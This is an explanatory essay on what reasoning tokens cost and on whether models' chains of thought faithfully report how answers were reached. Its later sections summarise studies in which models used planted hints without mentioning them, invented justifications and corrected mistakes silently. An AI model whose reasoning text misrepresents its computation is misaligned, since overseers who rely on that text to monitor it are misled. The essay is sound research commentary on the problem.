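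A gentler penalty for length reduces accuracy less. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and reduced the reward for correct answers that were too long. When these answers got no reward, the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers and scored 8% on the 2024 AIME. When they got half the usual reward, it scored 29% with an average of 5,350 tokens. Raising the reward to 70% of the usual amount improved accuracy on most tests by 2 to 7 points but made responses over 50% longer.

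Adjusting the length penalty for each reasoning step also helps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on the whole response cut its length by more than 56% but lowered the score on one mathematics test by 3.9 points, because it removed necessary steps too. A penalty adjusted for each step cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of accuracy.

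Zeng and colleagues use the model's own confidence to decide what to keep. They compare the log probability of each token with the average for the whole response, and treat the stretches with the highest scores as the core. When a correct attempt runs over a length limit, training discourages only the tokens outside the core. One version of the method gave these averages over four mathematics tests:

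| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | 5,890 | 2,023 | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 4,741 | 1,698 | 59.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 6,132 | 1,886 | 62.4% | 61.0% |
| Phi-Reasoning, 4 billion | 5,515 | 2,919 | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6,252 | 1,476 | 61.9% | 62.7% |

These savings are large, but the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The tests cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, and before training the largest Qwen model averaged 7,737 on AIME problems. Many of its attempts must have come close to the limit, and some were probably cut off before reaching an answer. In those cases, shorter reasoning would raise the score simply by letting the model finish.

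### Stronger models write less

Within a family of models, the stronger ones usually need fewer tokens for the same result. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance. GPT-6 Astra uses fewer than Sol at equal accuracy, although it doesn't always use fewer across its effort settings. *When2Think* found that the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo-3 was more accurate than the 7-billion-weight version and used fewer tokens. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly the same accuracy, but Lee and colleagues estimated an average token complexity of 18 for Sonnet and 42 for Haiku.

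Raschka attributes this to stronger models making fewer mistakes, which leaves them less to correct. They may also do more within each forward pass, as Astra's results without reasoning suggest. Only the second explanation implies that reasoning moves out of the text, which matters to anyone monitoring a model. Another possible cause is that each written step adds a chance of error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rises with length and then falls as such errors accumulate, and the best length is shorter for more capable models.

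The pattern is less reliable across models from different companies, because developers train their models to have different habits. On the hardest questions in *ThermoQA* (2026), a test of thermodynamics, Claude Opus wrote up to 53,000 tokens per question and Gemini wrote fewer than 3,000. Opus was only about 6 percentage points more accurate.

These comparisons use fixed sets of questions, so they can't show whether the minimum number of tokens still grows with the input for stronger models. A stronger model may need half as many tokens as a weaker one on inputs of a given length, but still need twice as many as before when the input doubles. Fewer tokens don't always mean less computation, because a larger model usually does more arithmetic per token.

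## What does a reasoning token cost?

Qwen publishes the design of its models, so anyone can calculate how much arithmetic, memory and time each token takes. The model card for *Qwen3 32B FP4*, a compressed copy of Qwen3-32B, lists 32.8 billion weights. Each of the model's 64 layers has 64 heads, which make attention comparisons in parallel. Each head has its own query of 128 numbers, but every group of eight heads shares one key and one value, so a layer stores only eight keys and eight values per token.

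### The arithmetic behind one token

For each token, a forward pass multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total. With 32.8 billion weights, these two operations per weight come to about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, however long the text is.

Attention adds work that does depend on the length of the text. For every earlier token, each head does one multiplication and one addition per number to compare its query with the key, and the same again to add in the value. That makes four operations for each of the 128 numbers:

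attention operations = 4 × layers × heads × head size × tokens so far

For Qwen3-32B, this is 4 × 64 × 64 × 128, or about 2.1 million operations per earlier token. After 1,000 tokens, attention adds only 3% to the operations done with the weights. After about 31,000 tokens, it requires as many operations as the weights do.

Over a whole chain of thought, the cost of attention grows with the square of the length, because each new token looks back at all the others. The sum 1 + 2 + … + *n* is about *n*² ÷ 2. Leaving out the prompt, the totals for Qwen3-32B are:

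| Tokens written | Operations with weights | Operations in attention | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹² | 2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 14% |
| 32,768 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 34% |
| 131,072 | 8.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 68% |

The last chain is four times as long as the one before it and takes about eight times as many operations.

### Why writing is slower than reading

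Arithmetic takes up little of the time needed to write a token. Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and on every pass the GPU has to fetch the weights from its memory. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) works out the consequences for Nvidia's H100, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each second, an H100 can do at most 10¹⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers and fetch at most 3.3 trillion bytes. Erdil assumes that real systems reach 70% of the peak arithmetic rate and 75% of the peak fetching rate, but the peak figures are good enough here.

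Qwen3-32B's weights take up 65.5 gigabytes. To generate one token for a single user, an H100 spends about 20 milliseconds reading them from memory and less than 0.1 milliseconds doing the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Reading a prompt wastes much less of the GPU's capacity. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can fetch the weights once and use them on every token. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about 0.07 seconds, while writing 1,000 takes 20 seconds because each pass needs the token produced by the previous pass.

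### Sharing the weights among users

A company can put the idle time to use by serving many people together. The GPU fetches the weights once and computes the next token for every conversation in the batch. Erdil gives the cost of a token in GPU time as

GPU time per token = max(time to fetch the weights ÷ *b*, time for one token's arithmetic)

where *b* is the number of conversations. The formula takes the larger of the two because the chip can fetch and calculate at the same time. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, and with short texts, Qwen3-32B would cost:

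| Conversations in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $11.03 |
| 64 | 50 | $0.17 |
| 300 | 50 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 25 | $0.04 |

Adding conversations to a batch makes each token cheaper without making anyone wait longer, up to about 300 conversations. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the model's weights from memory, so a bigger batch slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token.

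*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the same rule, in which the cost per token falls in proportion to batch size. Real systems save less than this rule predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement by Zhuang and colleagues in which increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, instead of the predicted 6.

One reason to expect a shortfall is that users can share the weights but not the KV cache. Qwen3-32B's cache takes 256 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), or 8 GiB (8.6 billion bytes) for a text of 32,768 tokens. The GPU has to fetch all of it to write one more token for one user. Each fetch takes 2.6 milliseconds, which works out to $1.45 per million tokens, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that time or cost.

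The caches must also fit in memory. The weights leave 14.5 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for one cache of this length. A machine with eight H100s could hold 66 caches, and tokens would then cost about $1.61 per million, forty times as much as in a large batch of short texts. The arithmetic per token only doubles at this length. For a model like Qwen3-32B, long reasoning is expensive mostly because of the memory it takes up, well before the squared term in the arithmetic matters much.

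### Limits on speed

Someone waiting for an answer may care more about speed than price. Splitting the model across several GPUs can make it generate tokens faster, because each GPU has fewer weights to fetch. But the GPUs have to combine their results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time. Past a certain number, extra GPUs slow the model down. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, Erdil calculates a maximum of 189 tokens per second, on 24 GPUs.

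The layers have to run in order, so adding layers slows a model more than lengthening its activation lists does. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, doubling the number of layers doubles the shortest possible time per token, while doubling the length of the activation lists multiplies it by about 1.6. A developer could add layers to let a model take more steps in a single pass, but every token would then take longer.

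Speculative decoding reduces the delay. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is possible because a model can process existing tokens in parallel. The software accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely each model rated it. At the first rejection, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft. This rule gives the output exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token itself.

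If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, one round yields on average

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, that is 2.95 tokens for each pass of the large model. Erdil estimates that this would take Llama 3.1 405B from 35 tokens per second to 71, with the cost rising only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million. It works best where the text is easy to predict, so it probably does less for the tokens that carry a surprising result.

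### What companies charge

Companies charge per million tokens, with separate rates for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the prices in the first row below, and Google lists those in the third. The prices for GPT-6.2 Astra come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026).

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
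|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | not compared | $3.75 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash is a cheaper class of model, and Google will double both of its rates on January 1, 2027. The other two cost 20% less than the models they replaced. Anthropic's cut came on November 9, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's followed about a week later.

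All three companies charge exactly five times as much for output as for input. For a single user on one GPU, writing took 300 times as long as reading, so most of that gap must disappear when companies serve many users together. We can't infer much more from the prices, because they also cover training, staff and profit, and outsiders don't know how large the models are.

Faster output costs more. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. Anthropic doesn't say how it achieves this, but smaller batches are one way. Erdil found he could match the speeds and prices of companies serving open models by assuming that a token's value to customers rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it is generated.

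Reasoning tokens count as output even if the user never sees them. Google calls them "thinking tokens" and includes them in its output price. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, Anthropic also bills them at the output rate on that model, and a limit on the length of a reply covers both the reasoning and the answer. A developer who sets the limit with only the answer in mind may get a reply that is cut off. At $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 hidden reasoning tokens cost 40 cents, while a visible answer of 300 tokens costs 1.2 cents.

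Users control the number of reasoning tokens only indirectly, by choosing an effort level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. *Behold Mythos!* lists the same five for Claude Fable 5, which always reasons before it answers. It also reports a 108-second wait for the model's first token. OpenAI says a higher effort level doesn't change a model's price per token but can change how many tokens the model uses.

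Willison tests new models by asking them to write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. The prompt is only a few words long, so nearly all of the cost is output:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ |
| Xhigh | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ |
| Max | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ |

When Willison first tried GPT-6 Astra in September, the model drew a pelican at low effort for 9.55 cents (Willison, 2026, *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*). Max effort cost more than six times as much.

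GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra at high and xhigh effort, but 40% more expensive at max. Dividing each cost by the price per token gives about 12,600 tokens for GPT-6 Astra at max and about 22,200 for GPT-6.2 Astra, an increase that more than cancelled the price cut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. One drawing per setting is too little evidence to contradict that, since a second attempt at the same setting could easily differ.

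The last few points also cost the most on broader tests. On the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 49 at low effort (an average of $0.63 per task), 52 at medium ($1.16) and 55 at max ($2.57).

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* combines price and accuracy into the cost of a correct answer:

cost per correct answer = price per token × average tokens ÷ accuracy

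The number of tokens per correct answer can be a misleading measure because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was right 42% of the time with 10 tokens and 81% of the time with 586. That is 24 tokens per correct answer in the first case and 723 in the second, about thirty times as many, but more than half of the 10-token answers were wrong. The measure is fair only when mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm.

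### Paying again for old text

An agent's reasoning and tool results become input in later rounds. If an agent works for 100 rounds and adds 2,000 tokens to its context in each, its software resends a total of 9.9 million tokens of old text to the model. This would cost $79 at Fable 5.2's ordinary input price. The 200,000 tokens of new text would cost only $4.80 if the model wrote half of them.

Caching the input reduces this cost. If the company still has the keys and values from the previous round, it doesn't need to compute them again, and the old text costs $2 at $0.20 per million tokens. Anthropic charges separately for storing the cache, and Franzen lists separate rates for five minutes and an hour. The discount applies only while the beginning of the text stays the same, because changing an early token alters the keys and values of the tokens after it.

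Very long contexts can also cost more per token. OpenAI adds a surcharge to GPT-6 Astra requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, although the model accepts over a million.

### Smaller caches and fewer lookups

Qwen3-32B already saves memory by sharing keys and values within groups of attention heads. If each of its 64 heads had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large, or 64 GiB for 32,768 tokens. The drawback of sharing is that heads in the same group have to search the same keys, even if they serve different purposes.

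DeepSeek-V3 uses another method, latent attention. For each token, a layer stores one shorter list of 512 numbers, from which the keys and values can be derived. In a model with Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, this would take 64 KiB per token instead of 256. Erdil points out that each head then has to work with lists of 512 numbers instead of 128, which quadruples the arithmetic for attention. In our example, attention would require as much arithmetic as the weights at about 7,800 tokens. On long texts, models of this kind therefore tend to reach the limit of the chip's arithmetic capacity before the limit of its memory bandwidth.

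Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the cache again, at some cost in accuracy if the rounding is too coarse.

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it for each new token. DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, uses a quick scoring step to choose 2,048 earlier tokens, and full attention is computed over only those. For Qwen3-32B at 32,768 tokens, the same limit would mean fetching 512 MiB per token instead of 8 GiB. The whole cache has to stay in memory because the next token may need a different selection. The scoring step still scores every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the length, though with a much smaller constant factor than full attention. If it misses a token that matters, the model computes its next token without it, but a later step can still select it.

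### Erasing finished work

The other methods shorten the text itself. Much of a chain of thought is useless once it has produced a result. In the sum from the first section, 340 and 68 have no further use after the model has reached 408.

In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark intermediate working so that software can delete it. One marker opens a piece of working, a second separates the working from its result, and a third closes the piece. Pieces can be nested. When a piece closes, the software removes everything in that piece except the result, and the model continues from the shorter text. In a logic puzzle, for example, the model might suppose that the first house is red, follow the consequences for several hundred tokens, and reach a contradiction. It then needs to keep only the conclusion that the first house isn't red.

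The saving is largest for a long computation that needs little memory. If a program runs for a million steps but never uses more than a thousand memory cells, an ordinary chain of thought has to keep a record of all million steps. Yang and colleagues proved that their method can simulate such a program while keeping an amount of text proportional to the thousand cells. It still writes tokens in proportion to the million steps, so it doesn't reduce the serial work. In one experiment, a model with 25 million weights and room for 2,048 tokens solved 97% of the versions it was given of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each of five houses.

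Deleting the working after the model has produced a result can take extra computation. The model computed the result's keys and values while the working was still visible, so they may contain information about it. To continue as though the working had never been there, the software has to run the result through the model again. This is fast because the model is processing existing text rather than generating it, but it also removes any useful information that was in the activations but not in the words.

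The bigger danger is deleting something that turns out to matter. If the result is wrong, the model can't check the deleted steps for the mistake and has to start again. Yang and colleagues trained their model on puzzles for which a program could write the steps and place the markers correctly. With an ordinary question, it's often unclear until much later which details were safe to remove.

### Reasoning in chunks

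*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide what to keep without any markers. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software clears the context and starts a new one with the original question and roughly the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers as usual. A model that ends a chunk without writing down what it needs will tend to fail, so training favors writing a usable summary of progress near the end of each chunk.

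A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained in this way to reason for up to 24,000 tokens, matched or outperformed one trained with a single context of that length. Given more tokens than in training, it kept improving after the single-context model had levelled off. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to reason for an average of 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 GPU with this method, instead of 27.

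Working in chunks may save less arithmetic for larger models. Suppose Qwen3-32B writes 131,072 tokens in chunks of 8,192, of which 4,096 are carried over each time. Attention then takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁶. But the model must also reread the carried-over tokens at the start of 30 chunks, which adds 8.1 × 10¹⁵ operations with the weights, so the total falls by only about 30%. The saving in memory is much larger. The cache never exceeds 2 GiB, compared with 32 GiB for the full text, so the same GPUs can serve many more users.

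The model can carry information from one chunk to the next only through those 4,096 tokens, which hold at most about 70,000 bits. That is plenty for a partial proof or a few running totals, but not enough for a problem that depends on thousands of intermediate results, however many chunks the model writes. *PENCIL* handles such problems better because its text can grow when a problem needs more memory.

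### Summarizing an agent's context

Agents fill their context with web pages, files and error messages as well as their own reasoning. When space runs out, the model usually writes a summary and continues from that, a process called compaction.

Compaction saves less money than it seems to. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 replaces 200,000 tokens with a summary of 5,000. Reading the old text from the cache costs 4 cents, writing the summary costs 20, and reading the summary as new input costs another 4. After that, each round is about 4 cents cheaper, so the agent needs around seven more rounds to recover the cost. The better reason to compact is that the agent would otherwise fill its context window and have to stop.

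In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed. An agent that loses that detail may try the same fix again. Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. In its programming tool Codex, OpenAI gives Astra an alternative in which notes carry over from one context window to the next and the model can search the old windows. Text that isn't in the notes is out of the model's context, but the model can still recover it if it detects that something is missing.

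Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do, suggest that carelessly discarding a model's reasoning can greatly lower its score. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, at a cost of $26,000. With OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The setups differ in more than one way, so we can't credit the whole gain to the preserved reasoning. Keeping more state didn't raise the bill here, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

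## Does the reasoning text report how the answer was reached?

People who pay for thousands of reasoning tokens may hope to get an explanation as well as an answer. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show how intermediate results can lead to an answer without explaining it. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next term, a program can multiply the first term by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, then add up the products:

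(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

A program that works this way needs all five earlier numbers to compute 42. Another program could compute each Catalan number from just the one before it, which for this term means 14 × 3. Both programs would write the same list, so someone who saw only 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 couldn't tell which method had been used.

The list can also have gaps. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes two terms on each run, writes down only the second, and recomputes the missing terms when it needs them. It would write 1, 5 and 42. The program would still need the 2 and the 14, but readers wouldn't see them.

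Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which convince a reader and give a valid route to the answer, from faithful ones, which reflect what caused the answer. Suppose a model memorized in training that 17 × 24 is 408, but still writes out 340 + 68 before answering. The working is correct, so it is plausible, but it isn't faithful if the model would have answered 408 whatever it had written.

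Many researchers assume faithfulness without testing it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Hints that change the answer

Most experiments add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning text mentions it, because nobody can compare the text with everything the model computed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who gave models biased prompts in 2023. In some prompts, the positions of the answers to the sample questions followed a pattern, and in others a supposed expert suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this rules out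 the simplest account, in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly by task and also varied with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion weights depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models in the same family. This kind of test measures whether the model uses the tokens, not whether the words describe the computation, so a model that reasoned in private shorthand could easily pass.

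In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Claude's reasoning texts were longer when they omitted the hint than when they acknowledged it, so lack of space didn't cause the omissions. Young also reports that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

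Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models, some of them released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the case counted towards

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases with hints written as text. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints consistently more often than smaller ones.

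Young used two methods to judge each case. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning by whether it depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claims | Faithful, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
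| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With the professor hint, the keyword search counts nearly all the texts as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counts barely half. The keyword search accepts any text that mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 could reject one that then gave other reasons for the answer. Both are reasonable readings of "acknowledges the hint", so a faithfulness rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 also differ between studies, with Young reporting 74.8% and Anthropic 39%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two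 studies.

In some of the unfaithful cases, the model may not have used the hint. An unsure model may change its answer whenever the prompt changes slightly, and if it picks another option at random, it will match the hint about a third of the time. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so he couldn't separate these cases from the rest.

The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

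As of early December 2026, no comparable results seem to be public for GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models. Outsiders can't easily run the test on a model whose developer hides its raw reasoning.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more faithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pairs of ordinary questions. In one pair, the first question is whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and the second swaps the two places. A model that answers them separately should say yes to one and no to the other.

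Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet a yes-or-no question comparing the release dates of two films, and it answered yes in all 25 attempts. It also answered yes in 23 of 25 attempts when the films were swapped. The model lacked the release date of one of the films, *Puratchikkaaran*, and gave different dates that fitted its answer each time. In other cases, a model measured a city by its official limits in one answer and by a larger area in the answer to the swapped question.

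The full test had 7,400 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or no on that type of comparison, and its mistakes followed that lean.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 16.3% |
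| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 3.2% |

Extended reasoning made Claude more consistent, but a larger reasoning allowance was worse than a small one. With the small allowance, it often declined to answer because it lacked information, whereas with the larger one it sometimes reasoned for longer and invented a justification for answering yes or no.

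Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer first and then find arguments for it. As evidence, they found traces of the lean in the activations before the reasoning began. But they acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then cause the answer. In that case the text would be wrong about the film but would still accurately report how the model reached its answer. The rates in the table are probably too high, because they come from an early version of the paper in which many of the qualifying pairs were ambiguous. A later revision reported much lower rates.

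The researchers also found models that corrected a mistake without mentioning it. In one word problem, a basket held twice as many bananas as the 70 that Raj had eaten. GPT-4o called the number in the basket *y* and wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, which is true only if *y* is zero. A later step used *y* = 2 × 70 = 140, which could not have come from the equation as written, and the final answer was right.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

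If a model determines its answer before it reasons in text, its activations should contain that answer before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models with no special training in reasoning. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:". From 500 sample questions per task, they computed the average difference in activations between cases that ended in yes and cases that ended in no, and used it to predict the answers to new questions.

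The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Correct without written steps | Correct with them | Prediction before any steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
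| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Prediction was hardest on logical deduction, where written steps helped most. Three of the other four models also did better on that task with written steps, while Gemma 2 2B got about 62% right with or without them. Prediction scores for all four were lower still, between 0.69 and 0.78. These results suggest that the models computed more of the answer while writing when the task required it.

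Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and the text changed to support it. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In other cases it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. When they did the same to a reasoning model, the answers rarely changed.

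Even when a model has an answer early, the reasoning text can still affect later passes and change that answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of correct answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although the models hadn't needed written steps for those questions.

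### Hints that need written work

If reasoning tokens store the model's state, we would expect the model in the Anthropic experiment to use a hint without writing about it. A hint like "the answer is A" is already in the prompt, where every later pass can attend to it, so the model has no intermediate result to store. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes this argument and tests it with hints that are too hard to use in a single pass.

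METR used mathematics questions with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then gave the model a clue. If the model answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. In one, a fake record of a software change set the answer to the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

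METR had each model solve the clues without written reasoning to find out which ones required it. METR counted a clue as trivial if the model put at least 99% probability on the right number, and as requiring written reasoning if the model put 1% or less on it. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

METR then examined 21,272 responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B to clues that needed written steps to work out. Only three seemed to contain neither the main steps nor any mention of the clue, and METR thought even those might be labelling errors.

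This standard is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful by the looser standard because the text contains all the arithmetic, even though the model made up the dream. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that work which needs tokens appears in the tokens, but it gives much less reason to trust a model's account of where its ideas came from.

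The prompt may also have influenced the results by making the models discuss the clues more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that made the models use them. METR got similar results with other prompts that encouraged the models to hide their reasoning, and an automatic detector could usually identify from the text that a model had used a clue.

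The models in this study date from 2025, and a clue that one model has to work through in writing may be trivial for a stronger one. Astra can follow ten lookups in a row without writing any of them down. If it can also work out some of METR's harder clues in one pass, we would expect the steps for those clues to disappear from its reasoning text.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An omission may also be harmless. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does so much in parallel that any short written account must leave things out. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the texts from three small Llama and Gemma models were unfaithful, but some of them passed other tests, such as whether the answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning.

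Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many attempts at each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from limited space. But the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts even if no single text improves. If each attempt mentions the hint 13% of the time, independently of the others, then the chance for 16 attempts is

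1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A person who reads one text would still miss the hint 87% of the time. When the hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text. Even when the text never mentioned the hint, some of the hint's effect came through the text. For example, a model might choose facts that favour the professor's answer and then rely on them. Those facts would help cause the answer, even though the text wouldn't say why the model chose them.

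### Comparing the written steps with the activations

A more direct test is to look for the intermediate results inside the model. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used small algebra problems, such as finding A given A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. After three examples in the prompt, the models wrote B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a simple classifier for every layer and position to predict the values of A and B from the activations.

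Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best classifier got A right 18% of the time and B 51%. During the written steps, both accuracies rose to nearly 100%, and the classifiers could identify each value shortly before it appeared in the text. The other eight models tested gave similar results. When a problem included a value C that the answer didn't need, the classifiers got it right at most 44% of the time, so the model may not have computed it.

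Kudo and colleagues then replaced some activations with those from a different problem. Replacing them at the later written steps often changed the answer to that of the other problem, while replacing them at the original question had little effect. For these sums, the model computed the answer as it wrote the steps. However, the problems were very simple, and the examples showed which steps to write.

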